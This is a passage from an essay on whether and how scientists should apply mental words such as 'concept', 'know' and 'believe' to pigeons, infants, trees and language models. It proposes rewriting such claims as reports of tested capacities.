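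Shani's point about combination is more important, because it concerns the strongest of the four criteria. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman tested something close to it in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025). In an earlier experiment, people had learned made-up words such as "wudsy" from examples. An object might be wudsy if it was blue or small, but not both. Loo and colleagues gave language models the same task, with descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" in place of pictures. The language models matched people's learning at least as well as the best earlier computer models, which have logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not" built in.

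To learn what "wudsy" means, a model has to build a new category out of old ones, which is a kind of free combination. Shani could reply that the model may be relying on learned associations instead of reusable rules, and cites evidence that language models do worse as problems combine more elements. But that evidence comes from much weaker models in 2023, and people also do worse on such problems. Loo and colleagues suggest that human logical concepts may work differently from the operations in a logic textbook. If so, a model that lacks strict rules of combination may be closer to us than Shani's standard implies.

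Judged by their behaviour, language models clearly meet the inference criterion. A good model that is told a friend is standing on the Golden Gate Bridge can work out which US state she is in and roughly what time it is there. Many models also catch some of their own mistakes mid-answer, without a hint from the user. They only partly meet Allen's condition about learning from these mistakes, because the improvement normally ends with the conversation.

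The table applies the four criteria to one concept for each system. "Disputed" means researchers disagree about what the evidence shows, and "not shown" means the experiments described above didn't test that criterion.

| System and concept | Sorting new examples | Noticing its own errors | Inference | Free combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple tree: spring | Partly, since a long warm spell in winter also opens its buds | No | No | No |
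| Pigeon: a person in a photograph | Yes, though it is disputed whether it recognises people or only visual features | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Five-month-old infant: a lasting object | Disputed: longer looking may reflect familiarity | Disputed: a long look may not be surprise | Disputed, for the same reasons | Not shown |
| Language model: the Golden Gate Bridge | Yes | Partly, within a conversation | Yes in its behaviour; disputed whether this takes a concept | Disputed: it may use associations instead of rules |

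## How scientists can use these words for non-human systems

Suppose the graduate student who trained pigeons to peck at photographs of people publishes her results under the title "Pigeons have the concept of a person". Many of her colleagues won't object, because they use "concept" for any ability to sort new examples. But her brother reads the title and concludes that pigeons know people have names and jobs. Scientists may apply a word to a system because it passed a weak test, and readers may then draw conclusions that only a strong sense of the word supports.

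Denying that an animal has a concept can also mislead readers, so it is no safer than saying that it has one. If a researcher who uses "concept" more strictly writes that pigeons have no concept of a person, a farmer may conclude that they can't tell a person from a fence post.

Computer scientists face the same problem. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) warns about describing an algorithm as "learning to understand" a problem. A member of the public who hears this may assume that the program has the understanding of the world that a person would need to answer the same question.

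### A program part called UNDERSTAND

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the American computer scientist McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers were fooling themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. A programmer can choose any name, because the name's English meaning doesn't affect how the program runs. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he ought to prove, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". Bender and Inie (2026) quote this passage with approval in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 does part of what understanding involves.

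A program might represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You* describes what happens when we rename the second symbol G1073. The program then contains only the statement that happiness is a G1073, which looks much less like knowledge. If we renamed HAPPINESS too, nobody could tell that the program was about happiness.

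The habit has continued since the programs of the 1970s. The American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that IBM's website said its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". She adds that researchers name their tests after the skills they hope to measure. A program that scores well on a test called "reading comprehension" seems to comprehend what it reads, even if the questions don't require comprehension.

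McDermott's standard still lets researchers give a better name to a program part that does impressive things under a dull one. A good language model does well by this standard, because it would still correct an essay that put the French government in Lyon if we called it G0034. Researchers need to take more care with the labels they give to patterns inside a model, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", because they choose these labels after looking at examples. They could check a label by showing a second researcher only the pattern's number and the texts that activate it, and seeing whether she chooses the same one.

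It is less clear how much such words mislead the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had 718 people in the United States read articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they all answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether it is good for society. The evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. A further 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, and their views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing did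 change.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, also found that human-like language had little effect. Inie and a co-author, Bender, both argue against such language. The team invented eight pairs of products, with a human-like description for one product in each pair and a plain description for the other. They asked 954 people which of each pair they would trust more, or which would work better for its users. Overall, people trusted the products with human-like descriptions no more than the others. In the first of the two studies, people did favour products described with words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide", but only about 57% of the time. The kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording.

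These results count against the idea that a few human-like verbs quickly change what people think about AI in general. Neither team tested whether readers draw unsupported conclusions about what a particular system can do. Chen and colleagues came closer by asking people directly about language models' mental capacities, and found that presenting the models as companions raised the ratings. McDermott, though, worried mainly about researchers, who may skip an experiment because a program's name makes the question seem settled.

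Scientists could avoid these words, use them literally, coin new ones, or let their meanings change and keep track of the changes.

### Leaving the words out

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker urge their colleagues to stop saying that brains and parts of brains know, believe or decide things. They think such sentences are nonsense rather than false. We can tell that a woman has decided to take the stairs because she looks at the queue for the lift, hesitates and turns away, and because she can give her reason. A region of her brain can't do any of this, so it is unclear what would count as the region deciding or failing to decide. She needs that region to decide, but this doesn't mean that the region decides, just as needing legs to walk doesn't mean that her legs go for a walk.

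Critics' best argument against using words like "know" and "decide" for non-human systems is that these words can make an unexplained ability look explained. If a scientist says that a woman decides because part of her brain decides, we still need to know how anything decides.

The argument is about the parts of a system, so it gives no reason to stop saying that a dog knows where its bone is. It would count against saying that one layer of a language model "knows" the capital of France, but it doesn't settle whether to say that the whole system knows it.

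The main objection is that past use of a word doesn't fix how people may use it in future. Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, points out that the Greek word "neuron" originally referred to plant fibres, yet neuroscientists make sense when they use it for nerve cells. They also make sense when they write that a certain kind of neuron "prefers" inputs of a particular frequency, because their colleagues know exactly what to measure.

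Bender and Inie want to avoid mental words for AI systems altogether. They recommend describing what people use a system to do, and saying what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". This is sound advice when somebody has to take responsibility, because "The chatbot lied to a customer" leaves out the company that put the chatbot on its website. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) adds a scientific reason: human comparisons shape how researchers think about and evaluate language models. Someone who thinks of a model as a student may give it school exams and never look for abilities or failures that no student has.

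But Bender and Inie's rule leaves out information when we want to know about the system itself. We can't learn from "Travellers use this program to book trains" whether the program will look for another train if the first is cancelled. They also write that AI "does not actually answer your questions", which could mislead a reader as badly as the opposite claim, because someone might conclude that its replies have no connection with what people type.

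Replacements for mental terms can be just as controversial. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) illustrates this with a comic scene in which an audience won't let a speaker talk about a model's "beliefs". She offers "subjective distributions", and someone objects that "subjective" implies a person having experiences. She tries "probability distribution", and is told that the numbers may not obey the laws of probability. She answers that people's estimates often don't either, but gives in and suggests "belief-like representation". Somebody asks what that means. Each replacement is vaguer or more awkward than "belief", and none of them ends the argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, likewise concludes that preventing false impressions doesn't require removing every mental term.

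### Taking the words literally

The American philosopher Carrie Figdor holds that when biologists report that fruit flies decide or neurons predict, we should normally read those verbs literally, as referring to the same capacities as they do in humans. Her view, literalism, doesn't imply that every such report is true, as a review of her book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses. For example, "The tree knows when spring has come" could be literal but false.

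Part of Figdor's argument is that common psychological verbs are more like "rotate" than "pirouette". "Pirouette" applies literally only to dancers, so "the earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor, whereas "rotate" applies literally to both dancers and planets, which have little else in common. If "decide" and "prefer" were restricted to humans, they should be like "pirouette", a rare and specialised verb.

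Her other main argument is that scientists use the same mathematical models for humans and other organisms. One of them, the drift-diffusion model, describes a choice between two options as a build-up of evidence. If x is the balance of evidence so far, then in each short interval:

change in x = v × (length of the interval) + random noise

The chooser takes the better option if x reaches a and the worse one if x reaches −a. The drift, v, is large when the options are easy to tell apart. If the noise has strength s, the model predicts:

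- probability of choosing correctly = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))
- average time to choose = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

With a and s both equal to 1, an easy choice (v = 2) takes 0.48 units of time and is correct 98% of the time. A hard one (v = 0.5) takes 0.92 units and is correct 73% of the time. People show this pattern when they judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. In a 2014 experiment by DasGupta and colleagues, fruit flies choosing between two strengths of a smell also took longer and made more mistakes when the strengths were close. Figdor argues that if the model describes what deciding is in people, it is reasonable to say that the flies decide too.

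But the same equation also describes a speck of pollen in a canal. A breeze pushes the speck towards one bank while the water jostles it at random, and a stronger breeze gets it to that bank sooner and more reliably. The speck doesn't decide anything. A defender of literalism can answer that the fly's drift depends on information about the smell, and that the outcome matters to the fly. This is a good answer, but it makes the case for saying that flies decide depend on those facts as well as on the equation.

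Critics also reply that biologists are only extending older, behavioural senses of these verbs. Gardeners have long said that ferns prefer shade, meaning that they grow better in it. When the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel wrote in 1962 of a cell in the visual system "preferring" a slit of a certain width and angle, they could have meant only that it fired more in response to one. On this reading, the report is literally true but doesn't attribute to the cell what we attribute to a woman who prefers tea.

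Figdor thinks nobody can separate real preferences from mere patterns of behaviour without assuming from the start that humans are special. She cites a report that four-month-olds "prefer" a moving display that resembles a person walking. The evidence is that they look at it longer, which isn't so different from a cell firing more. But this similarity could equally mean that psychologists are using "prefer" merely to describe a pattern of behaviour in babies as well.

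An anonymous reviewer of Figdor's article objected that saying a person prefers something has many consequences, but saying so of a neuron is just "a colorful redescription of the observed behavior". Figdor replies that this assumes what it should prove. The reviewer's idea is still useful, because we can check the consequences one by one. If a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, we expect her to choose tea over cocoa, to walk further for tea, and to be willing to pay a little more for it. A neuron that fires more for one frequency than for a second, and more for the second than for a third, will fire more for the first than for the third, but it can't make an extra effort to get the first frequency.

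Using a verb literally for non-human systems works best when the verb implies little. Scientists say that both infants and neurons habituate to a repeated stimulus, meaning that the response weakens with repetition, so readers have little to misunderstand. "Know" implies much more, because people who hear that someone knows a fact expect her to be able to use it in many ways. If "know" means the same for a tree as for a gardener, a biologist who says that a tree knows something needs more evidence than if the word had a weaker meaning for trees.

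Figdor expects the human associations of these words to fade as science refines them, much as chemistry changed what people understand by "gold". That may happen eventually, but today's readers still have those associations. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says she overlooks the possibility that an animal's capacity could be closely related to a human one without being the same or a lesser version of it.

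### "Cognize" and "belief*"

English speakers can shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you want to see?" but not in "Who do you want to win?" A child who has never had a grammar lesson can hear that "Who do you wanna win?" sounds wrong, though few adults can say why.

The American linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers know the rules behind such judgements, and that children are born knowing the principles common to all human grammars. Philosophers doubted that this was knowledge, since nobody had given the speakers any reason to believe the rules, and most speakers couldn't understand a statement of them. According to The New York Review of Books, an irritated Chomsky told the philosophers to say instead that children "cognize" grammar.

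An invented verb is useful because readers bring no expectations to it. If a linguist writes that a child "cognizes" a rule, nobody will ask where the child learned it or how sure she is of it, so the linguist can focus on finding out what the rule is.

But some of the doubts were about the rules rather than the word. In 1972 the American philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished between behaviour that merely fits a rule and behaviour that the rule guides. A falling stone fits the law of gravity but isn't guided by it, and several different rules may fit everything an English speaker says. Replacing "knows the rule" with "cognizes the rule" doesn't tell us which of them, if any, guides the speaker. Chomsky himself kept using "know" as well, and in 1986 he published a book called *Knowledge of Language*.

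In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide that Robots "Believe"*, the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) proposes adding an asterisk to the familiar word "belief", so that "belief*" means belief without any commitment to consciousness. He thinks it will be practical to say that some robots and language models believe* things. A household robot might believe* that the keys are in the kitchen if it goes there to fetch them and gives that answer when its owner asks where they are. Two engineers can then describe the robot in the same way even if one thinks that robots have no experiences and the other thinks they might.

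Schwitzgebel also says that people might be forgiven for forgetting to pronounce the asterisk. This concedes the main objection, because readers who drop the asterisk are left with "belief" and everything they associate with it. The same could happen to L. A. Paul's "instrumental knowledge" and to the "belief⁺" that Fierro and colleagues define for language models.

Technical definitions get lost. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, give the example of "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper that made the method famous left open whether the model was actually "reasoning", but its title said that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". LaCroix and colleagues coined "glosslighting" for using a word's familiar associations while keeping a narrow definition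 to retreat to. They say this can happen unintentionally, which makes the charge of glosslighting fairer but harder to test, because a title may leave out a qualification just to be short.

An experiment could test whether readers remember what a mark like Schwitzgebel's asterisk means. Researchers could give one group a report that a robot "believes*" the keys are in the kitchen, along with the definition of "believes*", and another group a report that the robot "stores and uses" this information. A day later, they could ask both groups whether the robot has experiences. If the first group said "yes" more often, the asterisk would have failed to stop readers from taking "believes" to imply experience.

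Figdor objects to new terms for a different reason. She thinks that separate words for humans and other organisms hide what they share and encourage people to rank them. The history of "echolocation" suggests that a new term needn't do this. The American zoologist Donald Griffin discovered the ability in bats, and people at first assumed that humans lacked it. There is now some evidence that humans can echolocate too, and the word applies to both, though they do it differently. Readers also can't fall back on an everyday sense of "echolocation", as they can with "belief*".

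### A word that changes from field to field

Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, suggests that we stop looking for the one correct meaning of a word like "understanding". He calls such concepts "travelling" because they take on different features in different practices while remaining recognisable. For example, people explain why a friend is angry, why an experiment gave an odd result and how to solve a problem in calculus, and it would be strange to say that only one of these is a real explanation.

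On his account, to understand something is to be able to do certain things, and which things depends on who is doing them and why. A pupil who understands calculus can solve the problems in her textbook. We expect more of a professor, and something different from an engineer. We also say that a child understands something well for a four-year-old, much as we say a child is tall for her age.

This doesn't make every use acceptable. Stokhof describes a watch that reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill and should stay in bed. It responds to the time but can't take account of anything else that matters, so he says it doesn't understand. He thinks our needs, our bodies and the physical world limit which uses of a word are worth having.

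The best argument for his approach is that it fits how people already use these words. Biologists, programmers and parents will go on using "know" and "understand" for their own purposes, and no one can stop them. His approach also replaces the question of whether language models understand, which has no agreed answer, with questions about what they can do and for whom that is good enough.

The main objection is that somebody has to keep track of the different meanings. Stokhof says that a concept tends to keep features from its original settings when people apply it to something new, and that ignoring the differences leads to misunderstanding. The student's title could mislead her brother in this way, because he doesn't know that "concept" means something different in her laboratory than it does at home. LaCroix and colleagues add that vagueness can be profitable, so a company selling an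 "intelligent" product may not want to explain what its engineers mean by the word.

Even so, the most workable approach is to let the meanings of these words change and track the changes, as long as scientists do the tracking themselves. The person who ran a test knows best what it measured, and can explain that where the word first appears in the paper.

### Three claims rewritten

A scientist can use words like "know" for a non-human system by stating what information the system has, what state carries it, what that state guides, how it can go wrong, and what test she used. The following claims about an infant, a plant and a language model all use "know", but some are better justified than others.

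**"Six-month-olds know that three is more than two."** Figdor cites experiments in which infants watched a puppet jump twice, again and again, until they lost interest. They then looked longer when it jumped three times. Infants who were used to three jumps looked longer at two. A careful report would say:

> Infants can tell a sequence of two jumps from a sequence of three. We tested this by repeating one sequence until they lost interest, then changing the number of jumps and timing their looks. Their memory of the repeated sequence affects how long they look at a new one, but its form in the brain is unknown. The memory could mislead them if it recorded how long the jumping lasted instead of the number of jumps.

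The information is only that the new sequence differs from the old one. The experiment doesn't show that the infants take three to be *more* than two, so it doesn't support the original claim. To test that claim, researchers could show older infants two biscuits going into one box and three into another, then let them crawl to either box.

**"Trees know when spring has come."** This becomes:

> The buds of many trees open when enough warmth has followed a period of cold. Changes in the activity of certain genes probably record the cold, and they help control when the buds open. A long warm spell in winter can open the buds before the last frost. We tested this by heating saplings in winter and spring and recording when their buds opened.

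The word "spring" has gone, but a fruit grower loses nothing by this, since she can still predict when her trees will blossom.

**"The model knows that Paris is the capital of France."** The British computer scientist Murray Shanahan offers a plain restatement of what happens when someone questions a language model. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he says that we are really giving the model a piece of text and asking which words are likely to come next. Like the remark that a chatbot only puts likely words together, this is equally true when the model names Lyon. A fuller version would be:

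> The model has the information that Paris is the capital of France. Numbers set during training store this information and make the model's text consistent with it when it is relevant. The model can make mistakes when a question is worded unusually or the user insists on another city. We tested it with 200 requests in ten languages, including questions, essays to correct and trips to plan, and counted how many responses were consistent with the fact.

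The number of requests is invented, but a real report should give both the number of requests and the number of failures. A model that gets 198 right differs from one that gets 120 right, although a headline could say that either "knows" the capital.

The table shows which conclusions a reader can still draw, assuming that the model did well.

| Original claim | Conclusions that survive | Conclusions that need other evidence |
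|---|---|---|
| Six-month-olds know that three is more than two | They can tell two jumps from three; a change in the number will renew their interest | They can count; they would choose three biscuits over two |
| Trees know when spring has come | Buds will usually open at about the right time; a long warm spell in winter may open them too early | The tree will wait if snow returns; it has some idea of the seasons; it looks forward to spring |
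| The model knows that Paris is the capital of France | It will usually cope with a new request that depends on this fact | It will stand by the answer if a user disagrees; it would notice if France moved its capital; it is conscious of the fact |

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to get. For example, an experimenter can find out in an afternoon whether a model keeps its answer when a user disagrees. But asking it more factual questions, such as questions about France, would not settle whether it is conscious of anything.

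The rewritten versions pass McDermott's test, since none of them uses "know" and readers can still learn from each what the system can do. They are too long for a title, but a title can use a verb that matches what the experiment tested. "Infants tell two jumps from three" is true and shorter than the original claim. "Tree buds respond to cold followed by warmth" would work for the saplings. The title about the language model could keep "knows" if the paper says what the researchers asked it, because the 200 requests covered most of what readers will expect of a model that knows the capital of France.
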